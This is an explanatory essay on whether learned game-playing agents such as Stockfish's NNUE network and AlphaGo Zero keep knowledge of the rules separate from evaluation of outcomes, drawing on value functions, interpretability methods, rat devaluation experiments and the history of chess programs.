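# Do Learned Game-Playing Agents Keep Knowledge of the World Separate from Evaluation of Outcomes?

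## What it means for knowledge and evaluation to be separate

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or backgammon. For decades programmers wrote these agents by hand, with separate pieces of code for holding the rules, trying out sequences of moves, and scoring the resulting positions. Agents now learn much of this instead. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s learned to score positions from experience. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, learned from 30 million positions from human experts' games and then from games against itself.

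In a hand-written chess program, a programmer can find the line that makes checkmate a win and change it. A neural network has no such line, only numerical weights that training adjusts until the network plays well. The network may still keep what it has learned about how the game works separate from how it rates outcomes. If it does, someone could in principle change its goal and keep its skill. If training has mixed the two together, a new goal requires new training, perhaps a lot of it.

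### The parts of an agent

Every game has a win condition, the rule that determines which final positions are won, drawn or lost. For an agent that plays only that game, the win condition is the goal. It is easy to change on its own. In noughts and crosses, for example, two players can agree that three in a row loses, and the legal moves stay the same.

A world model is whatever lets an agent predict what follows from an action. In a board game, that means the rules of play, such as where a bishop can go, what happens to a captured piece, and whose turn comes next. Checkmate in chess involves both the world model and the win condition. A program uses its world model to work out that the king is under attack and has no legal escape. The win condition is the rule that this position counts as a win for the attacker rather than a loss.

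A policy gives each legal move a probability. It can be a crude rule, such as capturing whenever possible, or a large network. Search means using the rules to try out sequences of moves before choosing one, so it needs a world model that a program can run. In most chess positions the end of the game is too far off for a search to reach, so the search stops partway and the evaluation function scores the position there without looking further ahead. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Evaluation* describes this score as an approximation to the chances of winning. It adds that a program that could see every line to its end would need only the scores −1, 0 and 1, for a loss, a draw and a win, and would have to look just one move ahead. No program can do this, so programmers use approximate values such as nine points for a queen and five for a rook.

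Learned agents often combine several of these parts in one network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor. Its network takes in a board position and outputs a policy, which is a list of move probabilities, and a value, which is a single number for the chance of winning. Most of the layers serve both outputs and are called the trunk. The small parts at the end that compute the policy or the value from the trunk's output are called the heads. The search uses both the policy and the value. At each position, it follows the move with the highest sum of average value so far and a bonus. The bonus is large for moves with a high policy probability and shrinks as the search visits them. When the search reaches a new position, it runs the network once to get the probabilities and value for that position.

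### What a value contains

A value function predicts the final result from a given position, assuming a certain way of playing on. The standard definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. For a policy $\pi$ and a position $s$, the value is the expected future reward:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots \;\middle|\; S_t = s\,\right]$$

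The $R$ terms are the rewards that arrive after each later step. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for an average over everything that might happen when play starts at $s$ and follows $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Board games are a simple case, because no reward comes until the game is over. With $\gamma$ set to 1, the formula shrinks to

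$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_f P_\pi(f \mid s)\, w(f)$$

where $f$ runs over the final positions, $P_\pi(f \mid s)$ is the probability that play from $s$ ends in $f$, and $w(f)$ is the result that the win condition assigns to $f$. In a two-player game $\pi$ has to cover the opponent's moves as well.

The rules of movement determine which final positions play can reach, the policy determines how likely each one is, and the win condition determines what each is worth. A position's value combines all three into one number that doesn't show what each contributed. A value of 0 may belong to a certain draw or to a position that each side wins half the time. Because the value also depends on how the opponent is assumed to play, a position that loses against a perfect opponent can have a high value against a careless one, and that high value is correct for a value function trained on games against the careless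 opponent.

A value is itself a prediction about the world, so facts about the world get into it even if nobody planned for that. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines a value network in a game where players gather resources and have to stay alive. The network was trained only to predict reward, but its output came to depend on whether the player could actually collect a diamond, which usually takes a tool such as a pickaxe, and on how food and water affect health. The paper concludes that the network had formed an implicit world model. That is a generous use of the term, since the next position can't be read off a single number, but the result does show that a value function can contain facts as well as preferences.

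A maze gives the clearest example of how much a set of values can leave out about the world. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze with a single goal and a reward for reaching it. The best possible value of a square is then $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, every square three steps away has the value 0.729. An agent with perfect values can pick the action that brings it closer to the goal. But when several squares are equally far from the goal, the values do not determine which of them an action leads to. Different mazes can therefore have the same values, a problem called value equivalence.

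### Two games with the same values

A still smaller example shows the disadvantage of this when the goal changes. You choose L or R, and the opponent then chooses the final result from the two that your choice leaves. You want the highest result and the opponent wants the lowest, so the value of each choice is the lower of its two results, and the value at the root, where you choose, is the higher of those two values. After the goal changes, every result has the opposite sign, so wins become losses and vice versa, but the moves stay the same.

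| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Results open after L | +1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Results open after R | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Values of L and R | 0 and −1 | 0 and −1 |
| Value at the root | 0 | 0 |
| After the flip: results open after L | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| After the flip: results open after R | +1, +1 | +1, 0 |
| After the flip: values of L and R | −1 and +1 | 0 and 0 |
| After the flip: value at the root | 1 | 0 |

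Suppose an agent has stored only the values for the old goal. Its memory is then identical for both trees, so no calculation on that memory can return 1 for tree 1 and 0 for tree 2. Flipping the signs of the stored values, for example, gives 0 for L, +1 for R and +1 at the root, which is right for tree 1 but wrong for tree 2. In tree 2, the opponent used to answer R with the result −1. Under the new goal that result becomes +1, so the opponent picks the 0 instead. An agent that has the rules and receives the new win condition works through each tree again and gets both right.

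The agent in this example is an extreme case because it stores only its values. A trained network computes a great deal in its inner layers before the value head produces an output, and some of that information may well remain useful if the goal changes. We can't work out how much by arithmetic, so we have to inspect the network or test it.

### Structure, representation and function

The claim that an agent keeps knowledge and evaluation separate may mean that it has separate modules, that it has separate internal features, or that it can take on a new goal. Evidence for one of these is weaker evidence for the others than it looks.

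Separation by structure means that different modules do the two jobs. The hand-written chess program has it, and anyone can check this by reading the design. With learned modules the design is a poor guide, because separate modules may not take on separate jobs. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks from two modules of 25 artificial neurons each. Each module received its own picture of a digit, and the task required the modules to exchange roughly one bit of information. The researchers varied the number of connections between the modules and measured how far each module specialised in its own digit. On the usual scale of modularity, two such modules with no connections between them score 0.5. Networks scoring above 0.4, which had fewer than one in nine of the possible connections between modules, still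 specialised only weakly, and specialisation rose sharply only close to 0.5. These are toy networks, and their modules did specialise when neurons and connections were scarce enough.

Separation by representation means that different internal features carry the two kinds of information, possibly within the same module. When a network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activity. Researchers often treat this list as a point in a space of many dimensions and a feature as a direction in that space. Facts about the board could lie along some directions and the rating of the position along others, even if every neuron takes part in both. Such mixing is common. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) notes that in most transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, individual units respond to combinations of features.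 The paper therefore looks for functional parts that are not single neurons. Different patterns of activity for two abilities are not enough to identify such parts, so the paper tests each candidate by ablation, which means disabling it. Disabling a real part should impair one ability and leave the rest mostly intact.

The simplest tool for finding features is the probe, a small model trained to predict a specific fact from a network's internal activity. For example, one could record the activity on ten thousand chess positions, label each position by whether the white king is in check, train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activity, and test it on new positions. If the classifier does well, the activity contains the information, but the network may not use it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports an example in language models trained by reinforcement learning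 to play a board game. At every layer, probes distinguished boards that cannot be reached through legal play from ordinary boards with perfect accuracy, yet the models still proposed ordinary moves on the impossible boards.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses a piece of information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some of a network's activity during one run with activity saved from a run on a different input. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) lays out the steps. The experimenter picks two inputs that differ in one fact and lead to different answers, say two chess positions that are alike except for one pawn. The experimenter runs the network on the first position and saves the activity of some component, then runs it on the second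 with the saved activity pasted in at that component. If the output shifts towards the answer for the first position, the component handles information that the answer depends on.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a network's activity to change its behaviour. Researchers usually get the direction by subtracting the activity under one condition from the activity under a contrasting one (*Negative Before Positive*, 2026). If a chess network had a direction that represented only the desirability of checkmate, reversing it should produce a player that avoids giving mate but still makes only legal moves. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that infinitely many directions can have equivalent effects on behaviour when the experimenter works at a single layer, so even this result would not prove that the network stores its goal in that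 direction.

Knowledge and evaluation are separate in function if an agent can adapt its behaviour to a new goal without relearning. Separation in function and separation in structure can each exist without the other. A single undivided network might take a description of the goal as part of its input and play well for whatever goal it receives. Another agent might keep the rules in a separate module and still fail when the goal changes, because the evaluation function that guides its search was trained on games played under the old win condition.

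### Testing for function: outcome devaluation

Psychologists developed a test for separation by function long before anyone needed one for networks. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected some of them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever was returned, it no longer delivered pellets, and the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start.

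No rat had ever pressed the lever and then felt sick. The usual explanation is that the rats combined two pieces of knowledge, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. In the terms used above, the first belongs to the world model and the second to the goal. A rat with only a stored value for pressing would have kept pressing. This explanation has wide support, though not every psychologist accepts it.

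The lever has to be disconnected during the test because, if pressing still produced pellets, the rats could learn from the bad pellets, and the experimenter could not tell old knowledge from new learning. The rat experiment in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* used the same precaution: the rats had ten minutes with both trained actions available and no reward for either. Afterwards the experimenters offered both foods freely to check that the devaluation had worked. Feeding an animal its fill of one food is a gentler way to devalue it than poison, but the animal may then press less because it is full. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* addresses this by testing every mouse twice, each time after 45 minutes with a flavour, once the one it had worked for and once another. Mice with limited training pressed less after the flavour they had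 worked for.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes goal-directed actions from habits. An animal performs a goal-directed action for the outcome it expects, whereas a cue triggers a habit regardless of what the outcome is now worth. In 1982, Adams found that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the reward was devalued, while rats trained with 500 hardly changed. But the paper also reports that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people through very long training and failed each time. This is a reason for caution in inferring that an agent trained on millions of games must act entirely from habit.

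Schulz and Scheuber apply the test to machines. Experimenters train an agent with rewards, then either set the reward for one outcome to zero in a separate phase or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. They then watch what the agent does without giving it feedback. Schulz and Scheuber warn that an agent can solve simple tasks of this sort in many ways, so behaviour alone is weak evidence, and they put more weight on interventions such as silencing the pathway from cue to response. The natural version for a board game is to change the win condition, freeze the weights and look at the moves. But a network whose only input is the board has no way to receive the new win condition, so it fails automatically, and it is more informative to measure how much retraining it needs. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) turns this idea into a score, using two tasks with the same dynamics and a reward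 that differs in one region. The more additional training an agent needs to pass on the altered task, the larger its regret.

An agent can also pass such a test without planning with a full model. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses the successor representation, a stored prediction of which states an agent will visit later, kept apart from the rewards in those states. In the second formula above, this amounts to storing $P_\pi(f \mid s)$ and looking up $w(f)$ afresh each time. An agent built this way adjusts immediately when a pellet turns bad, so it would pass the early devaluation experiments, which changed only rewards. But its stored predictions still assume the old way of playing. In tree 2, it would have stored that R ends in the result −1. If that result were changed to +1, the agent would choose R, expecting a win that the opponent would not allow. A lever works the same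 way after the pellets lose their value, but an opponent changes its reply when the values of results change, so a test that uses a two-player game needs positions like this one.

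## Chess programs from hand-written to learned evaluation

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon published a design for a chess program that kept the rules, the search and the scoring separate. He split the program into ten parts, numbered T0 to T9. T0 makes a move on the stored board. T1 to T6 each list the moves of one kind of piece, and T7 combines the lists and removes any move that leaves the player's own king in check. T8 scores a position. T9, the master program, uses the other parts to choose a move.

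T0 to T7 make up the world model. They can play legal chess without the other two by picking moves at random, but when Shannon played a few games against random play, he usually won by checkmate in four or five moves.

T9 chooses by minimax, the calculation used to value the two small game trees above, with scores from T8 in place of final results. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so each extra move by both sides multiplies the number of positions by about a thousand. Shannon calculated that a machine scoring a million positions a second would need more than 16 minutes to look three moves ahead for each side. The search therefore has to stop early and rely on T8's scores.

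### Shannon's formula

T8 computes a weighted sum:

$$f(P) = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \cdots$$

Each $\Delta$ is White's count minus Black's. $K$, $Q$, $R$, $B$, $N$ and $P$ count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. $D$, $S$ and $I$ count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are three kinds of weak pawn. $M$ is mobility, the number of legal moves. The dots stand for further terms. Shannon called the last two weights rough estimates.

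In one example position, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on b2 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. The a7 pawn is isolated because Black has no pawn on the neighbouring b-file to defend it.

| Term | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kings | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Rooks | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
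| Isolated pawns | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Legal moves | 20 | 22 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | | −0.7 |

By the formula, Black is slightly ahead. But if it is White's turn, White can checkmate by moving the rook to d8, because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. No term in the formula covers this, but a short search finds it. Shannon deliberately left most such tactics out of the formula. He wrote that the evaluation should cover effects that last longer than the lines the program calculates, and that forks and discovered checks are better left to the search.

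The isolated pawn does Black no immediate harm, but over the next twenty moves White may attack it and Black may have to tie a rook to its defence, and that rook may then be needed elsewhere. A program that could search all of that play would need no term for isolated pawns. The half-point penalty summarises how such games tend to go. Shannon took it from the experience of chess players and warned that rules like this have only "a kind of statistical validity". *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* (Lombardo, 2024) describes the evaluation as a single number that has to carry information about the whole subtree below a position. Even a hand-written evaluation therefore contains knowledge of the world, in the form of predictions about play that the program has not searched.

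Shannon's evaluation function also includes the goal of the game, checkmate, which he added "artificially" by giving the king a weight of 200, more than all the other terms together. (Taken literally, this requires the search to continue past mate to the capture of the king, since neither king leaves the board in legal play.) The other terms don't refer to mate, but their weights make sense only because mate wins. A queen is worth nine because it helps to give mate and to prevent it. If a programmer wanted the program to get itself mated and changed 200 to −200, the program would find any forced loss within the range of its search, but otherwise it would keep winning queens and protecting its pawns, because the other weights would still be set for winning.

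In games that allow an exact evaluation, knowledge of the rules and evaluation of outcomes are completely mixed. Shannon's example is Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from one pile at a time. The pile sizes are written in binary, one under another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move is in a losing position, and otherwise that player can win. With this rule, a player needs to search only one move ahead. The rule depends on the legal moves and on whether taking the last match wins, but neither appears in it. The goal also cannot always be inferred from a position's value. Two piles of two matches are a losing position for the player to move whether taking the last match wins or loses the game.

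### Eight thousand patterns in Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, implemented Shannon's division in hardware. Its chess chip consisted of a move generator, an evaluation function and a search control (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). The machine had 480 of these chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches against Kasparov.

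The evaluation was still a sum, but it used roughly 8,000 patterns instead of Shannon's handful. According to slides from the Hot Chips conference, the designers wanted it to contain every evaluation term in the chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of computers. Campbell and colleagues give one table in full, for rooks on files, the columns of the board. For each file, the chip checks whether an enemy pawn stands on it, whether a pawn of the rook's own side does, how many rooks are free of their own pawns, how central the file is, and how well the opponent blocks or guards it. The five results select one of 192 entries in a table for each colour, and the entry gives the number of points. One possible result for the last check is that the rook could safely move to the seventh or eighth rank. The chip has to work out whether that move is possible and safe, so the scoring already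 uses the rules of movement.

Deep Blue's evaluation function also gave a bonus when the opponent had a "hung" piece, meaning one that can be captured at a profit. The more careful of the term's two versions analysed the sequence of captures in greater detail, which is a small search encoded as a pattern with a score. Shannon had assigned to evaluation the effects that last beyond the move sequences a program calculates, but conceded that many features are borderline. Deep Blue's designers put some tactics in the evaluation function because the hardware could recognise them in a fixed time.

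The point values also depended on each other. The chip multiplied the king-safety score by a factor based on how much material was left, so an exposed king counted for a lot with most pieces on the board and for almost nothing in an endgame. Campbell and colleagues note that Deep Blue therefore tended to trade pieces when its own king was the less safe one. This tendency came from the search and the two scoring rules, not from an explicit instruction to trade.

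Deep Blue kept the exact result separate from the estimate only for positions in its endgame databases, where the exact result was known. The databases covered all positions with five or fewer pieces and used one bit per position to record whether it was lost. When the search reached one of these positions, the program gave it a two-part score, with the exact result first and the ordinary evaluation only as a tie-breaker. Between two drawn endgames, it chose the one the evaluation rated higher.

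People chose most of Deep Blue's features and weights. After the program lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team spent most of its time on the evaluation and added new patterns, many of them to address specific problems from those games and from practice against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The team also used an automatic method, which showed that the hand-set weights for the pawns sheltering the king were consistently too low, and raised them before the rematch. This small use of learning adjusted the weights of features that the designers had already defined.

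### Stockfish replaces its formula with a network

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers develop in the open. Until 2020 its only evaluation was a descendant of Shannon's formula, which its developers now call the classical evaluation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes it as a function of chess concepts that experts wrote by hand and tuned with test games on volunteers' computers. On 6 August 2020 the project added a second evaluation, a small neural network. Both return a number for a position, and the same search can use either.

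In 60,000 fast test games, the version with the network scored 63% of the points against the version without it, a lead of about 93 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. Both versions used the same rules of chess and the same kind of search. The network was easy to swap in because the program kept evaluation structurally separate from the rules and the search.

NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the letters in reverse order. Yu Nasu introduced this type of network in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Efficient updates let the network work inside a search that visits tens of millions of positions a second. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* explains how these updates work in the first version of NNUE used in Stockfish.

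The input is a list of yes-or-no statements, each giving the positions of one king and one other piece, such as "My king is on g1 and my knight is on f5." The king can stand on any of 64 squares, and so can each of the ten other kinds of piece, five for each side. Adding one unused slot for each king square, left over from shogi, gives 64 × 641 = 41,024 inputs. The network gets two of these lists, one from each player's point of view. At most 30 statements in a list are true at once, because there are at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

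Each fact $i$ has its own column of 256 learned numbers, $W_i$. The first layer adds up the columns of the true facts, plus a fixed column $b$:

$$a = b + \sum_{i\ \text{true}} W_i$$

When a knight moves from d4 to f5, one fact stops being true and another becomes true. The engine does not add everything up again but only corrects the old sum:

$$a' = a - W_{\text{knight d4}} + W_{\text{knight f5}}$$

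A capture takes one more subtraction. Only a king move requires recomputing the sum for that king's list from scratch, because every fact in the list includes the king's square.

The two sums make 512 numbers. The network limits each one to between 0 and 127, then passes them through two layers of 32 neurons to a single output, the score for the player to move. The first layer has about 10.5 million weights and the rest together have about 17,500. Most of what the network has learned is therefore a table of what each piece on each square contributes, given where the king is. The later layers combine these contributions in a much smaller calculation. Even so, the network halved Stockfish's speed, from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million, but the better scores more than made up for searching fewer positions.

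The weights in $W_i$ are unlabeled, and the column for the knight on f5 encodes whatever made the final score more accurate during training. This might include the facts that the knight attacks g7, that such knights are hard to chase away, and that positions like this are good for its owner. In Deep Blue, one could identify the condition for a pattern and the points it earned. In the learned network, the condition is explicit only at the input, and after the first sum the same numbers encode both its effects and its value.

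The network's input also omits facts needed to determine the legal moves. It does not include whether a king may still castle or whether a pawn has just moved two squares, which decides if an en passant capture is legal. Two positions with different legal moves can therefore have identical inputs, so no probe could recover the legal moves from the network. cp4space explains that this does no harm because the network only gives rough scores at the ends of the search, and the search uses the full rules to get there.

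### A material path beside a positional one

In May 2021 the developers built a division into the network by sending a few of the first layer's outputs straight to the end, past the later layers. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210518-1606*, measured the new design as about 22 Elo stronger at short time controls. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the direct path is meant to help the network learn positions with unbalanced material. It works like a piece-square table, an old chess programming method that adds up a listed value for each piece on its square. The remaining outputs still go through the small later layers. The engine chooses among eight versions of those layers based on the number of pieces on the board.

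The network has two outputs, and Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210522-1909*, suggests reading one as the value of the material and the other as the value of where the pieces stand. For a time, the engine saved work by using only the material output in some positions. Four days after suggesting this reading, Nicolet removed the shortcut because the better scores seemed to make up for the lost speed (*Dev Builds » 20210526-2321*, 2021).

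The two paths are in a way structurally separate, but both carry evaluation. One adds up what pieces are worth singly and the other handles combinations. The labels are also only an interpretation. Training corrects the sum of the two outputs, so the positional path can come to account for part of a knight's worth if that makes the sum more accurate. As with Béna and Goodman's toy modules, structural separation does not guarantee that each part has its own function.

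### Learning from search scores

To train a network on positions, someone has to supply the right answers. For the first Stockfish networks the answers came from searches. The classical engine searched millions of positions to a moderate depth, and the network learned to predict the score of the search from the position alone. In symbols,

$$f_{\text{new}}(s) \approx S_d(s;\, f_{\text{old}})$$

where $S_d(s; f_{\text{old}})$ is the score that a search $d$ moves deep gives position $s$ when the old evaluation scores the positions at the end. If the match were perfect and every line had the same length, a search of depth 10 with the new evaluation would give the same result as one of depth $10+d$ with the old. Real networks fall short of that, but the formula makes precise what was informal in Shannon's case. His isolated-pawn penalty stood in for search that nobody had done. The network's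 score stands in for search that a computer did do, once, before the game. The procedure can also repeat, with the improved engine producing answers for the next network.

The result of the game can enter the answer as well. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005*, lists the settings for a later network, including a number $\lambda$ that sets the mixture:

$$t = \lambda\, \sigma(q) + (1-\lambda)\, r$$

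Here $q$ is the search score, $\sigma$ converts it into an expected result between 0 and 1, and $r$ is the actual result of the game. The first stage of training used $\lambda = 1$, which means search scores only, and the second used $\lambda = 0.8$. The win condition determines $r$ directly and affects $q$ through every line in which the search found a mate or a draw. So the network learns the goal from all of its training targets and has no input or weight set aside for it.

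Scores have also changed meaning. Shannon measured them in pawns, but since version 15.1, an evaluation of +1 in Stockfish has referred to the likelihood of winning rather than a one-pawn advantage. Stockfish uses a separate small model to convert scores into chances of a win, draw or loss. In *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, Nurnberg (2026) updated this model with data from two million games. Because the model describes games between versions of Stockfish, its estimates apply to a particular way of continuing the game, which fits the definition of a value.

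### Removing the classical evaluation

Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation after the network was merged. Three days after the merge, Vizvezdenec (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200809-1926*, made the choice between the two evaluations depend on the number of pawns, reasoning that positions with more pawns are harder to judge. Some hand-written rules also adjusted the network's output. Nicolet (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200928-2042*, scaled the score by the number of pawns so that Stockfish would keep pawns on the board when ahead and exchange them when defending.

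By 2023, Stockfish used its classical evaluation only for positions that one side's extra material had nearly decided, where the evaluation's speed mattered more than its errors. The developers then deleted it. According to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the code made up about a quarter of Stockfish, and removing it lost between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo in three tests of 100,000 games each. The developers had hoped to get new inputs for the network from the old code, but this "did not materialize", according to the same note.

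The 2 Elo difference measures how much the classical evaluation added when it assisted the network in lopsided positions. It doesn't measure the value of seventy years of chess knowledge, because the network had already learned most of what the old terms expressed. The first networks were trained on the results of searches that used the classical evaluation, so some of the experts' judgement passed into the weights. The experiment shows that the program no longer needed the knowledge in a form people could read.

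Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the hand-written evaluation, and it used a second, smaller network to score easily decided positions quickly. Stockfish kept the smaller network until May 2026. The engine chose between the two networks by the difference in material, and *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (anematode, 2026) links to a game in which this method failed. The position was a fortress, a set-up that the side with less material can hold indefinitely. Because the material difference was large, every position in the search went to the smaller network, which misjudged it. Material is evidence about the result, but a program that uses it to decide how carefully to evaluate a position will miss the cases where that evidence is misleading.

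### Threats and pawn pairs as inputs

In November 2025, two years after the old code was removed, hand-chosen chess facts returned as inputs to the network. The change, which sscg13 (2025) describes in *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* as the work of many people over half a year, added "threat inputs". Each threat input represents a particular piece on one square attacking a particular piece on another. Attacks on a piece of the same side are also included, as defences.

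The older inputs already include where every piece is, so the network could in principle work out the threats, but its design makes that hard. A bishop on b2 attacks a rook on h8 only if the five squares between them are empty. The first layer just adds up one column per piece and can't check this, so the few neurons in the later layers have to do it. Shortly before the change, Stockfish's *nnue architecture* source file specified a first layer 3,072 numbers wide, followed by layers of only 15 and 32 neurons. With threat inputs, the engine uses the rules of movement to trace the diagonal itself and gives the network the result as another fact with its own column.

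The win counts in the commit correspond to a gain of roughly 2 Elo at short time controls, 4 at long ones and 7 at very long ones. People were surprised that the gain grew with more time. In Hai, Modern Times and pohl4711 (2025), *Stockfish TI is coming*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, one contributor had expected better scores to matter most when the search is small. Another answered that the extra inputs slow the engine down, so it needs more time to make up for the lost speed, and that more accurate scores may also make the search more efficient.

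Part of the gain could come from the number of new weights rather than from the facts the network receives. sscg13 (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, later removed the threats against kings, which saved 13 megabytes, and the engine passed its tests for loss of strength. Those weights, at least, contributed little, so which facts the network receives seems to matter as well as how many. evangambit, in *NNUE incomplete?*, recommends choosing facts that mean something in chess and rarely change from move to move. According to an earlier post in the thread, pawn attacks probably wouldn't add anything, because a white pawn on e4 always attacks d5 and f5.

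Stockfish eventually gained inputs for relations between two pawns. In *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*, anematode (2026) added an input for a pawn blocked by another pawn directly ahead. Version 19, released in September 2026, has a broader set of pawn-pair inputs and drops some threat inputs as redundant. The developers measured it at up to 44 Elo above version 18, but that gain comes from all the changes together.

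Deep Blue's designers wrote down both the patterns and their values, whereas for these inputs Stockfish's developers write down only the patterns, and training finds a column of numbers for each one that includes its value. People again supply part of the knowledge and leave the evaluation to learning. This division holds only at the network's input. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260610-0640* (2026) explains that since June 2026 the engine has kept a single running sum for each side that combines the threat columns with the piece columns, so from that point on no number belongs to a threat alone.

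### Corrections and new labels

Some of Stockfish's learning happens during the game. Version 18 uses "correction history", which adjusts the network's scores according to patterns found during the search. When a search shows that the network's first estimate for some kind of position was too high, the engine lowers its estimates for similar positions. The corrections are stored in tables outside the network, whose weights stay the same. The developers credit these corrections and other refinements of the search with better handling of stalemates and fortresses. The program can therefore revise its evaluation of a position without retraining, as long as the search can still detect the error. The search does this using the ordinary win condition and the same network's scores further down the tree.

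Stockfish's developers make larger revisions to the training data. In 2021 they began using positions from Leela Chess Zero, an engine whose much larger network learns from games against itself. The training data for Stockfish 14 combined billions of Leela's scored positions with billions of Stockfish's own. Version 18 used over 100 billion positions, and for version 19 the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of positions.

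Rescoring a training set keeps the positions and replaces their scores. A programmer can do this because the training set stores positions and scores in separate columns. The trained network no longer keeps them separate, so new scores require a new network. A new win condition would also require one. The move generator and the code that detects threats could stay the same, but the scores, and every weight fitted to them, would be out of date.

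## Policy and value in one network

Stockfish's network only scores positions, while AlphaGo also learned to propose moves, at first with a separate network for each task. Silver (2016) reports that the 13-layer policy network predicted 57.0% of human experts' moves in positions held back from training. The value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. During a game, the search used the policy network to narrow down the moves. It scored positions with both the value network and quick playouts to the end of the game by a simpler policy.

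The policy and value networks were separate modules, but they did not separate knowledge from the goal. A move gets a high probability because it helps to win, so the policy network depends on the win condition as much as the value network does. If the rules of Go changed so that the smaller territory won, the policy network would give high probabilities to bad moves, and the value network would give high values to losing positions.

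### One trunk, two heads

AlphaGo Zero replaced the two networks with one, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its input is a stack of 17 board-sized grids showing each side's stones in the current position and the previous seven, and whose turn it is. The policy head returns 362 probabilities $p$, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value head returns a number $v$ between −1 and +1. In the smaller of two versions, the shared trunk has 39 layers, the policy head adds two and the value head adds three, so the two outputs share nearly all of the computation.

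In symbols, the search described earlier follows the move $a$ from a position $s$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$P(s,a)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through it, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ scales the bonus. Suppose there are two legal moves. The first has a probability of 0.8, and the search has tried it 70 times, with an average value of 0.10. The second has a probability of 0.2, and the search has tried it 30 times, with an average value of 0.20. With the constant set to 1, the first move scores 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21 and the second 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26, so the search tries the second move next, although the policy head gives the first a higher probability.

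### One cycle of self-play

Training starts from random weights. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 search simulations per move. For each position, the program stores the search's own move probabilities $\pi$, calculated from the visit counts. In the example above, they would be 0.7 and 0.3 if the search stopped there. When the game ends, the program scores it and adds the result $z$ to every stored position, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.

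The network then trains on random batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games. It adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the value head's prediction. If the head predicted 0.2 and the player won, which counts as 1, the term is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The second term is smallest when the policy head's probabilities equal those of the search, so in the example training would lower the first move's probability from 0.8 towards 0.7. The third term keeps the weights small. The value and policy errors both pass back into the trunk, where each weight gets a single correction that combines the two.

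After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The first full run took three days and 4.9 million games, and the resulting program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

The win condition directly determines only $z$, but $z$ affects $v$, which affects the averages $Q$ that guide the search, and these affect the visit counts and the policy. By the end of training, every output of the network depends on the win condition.

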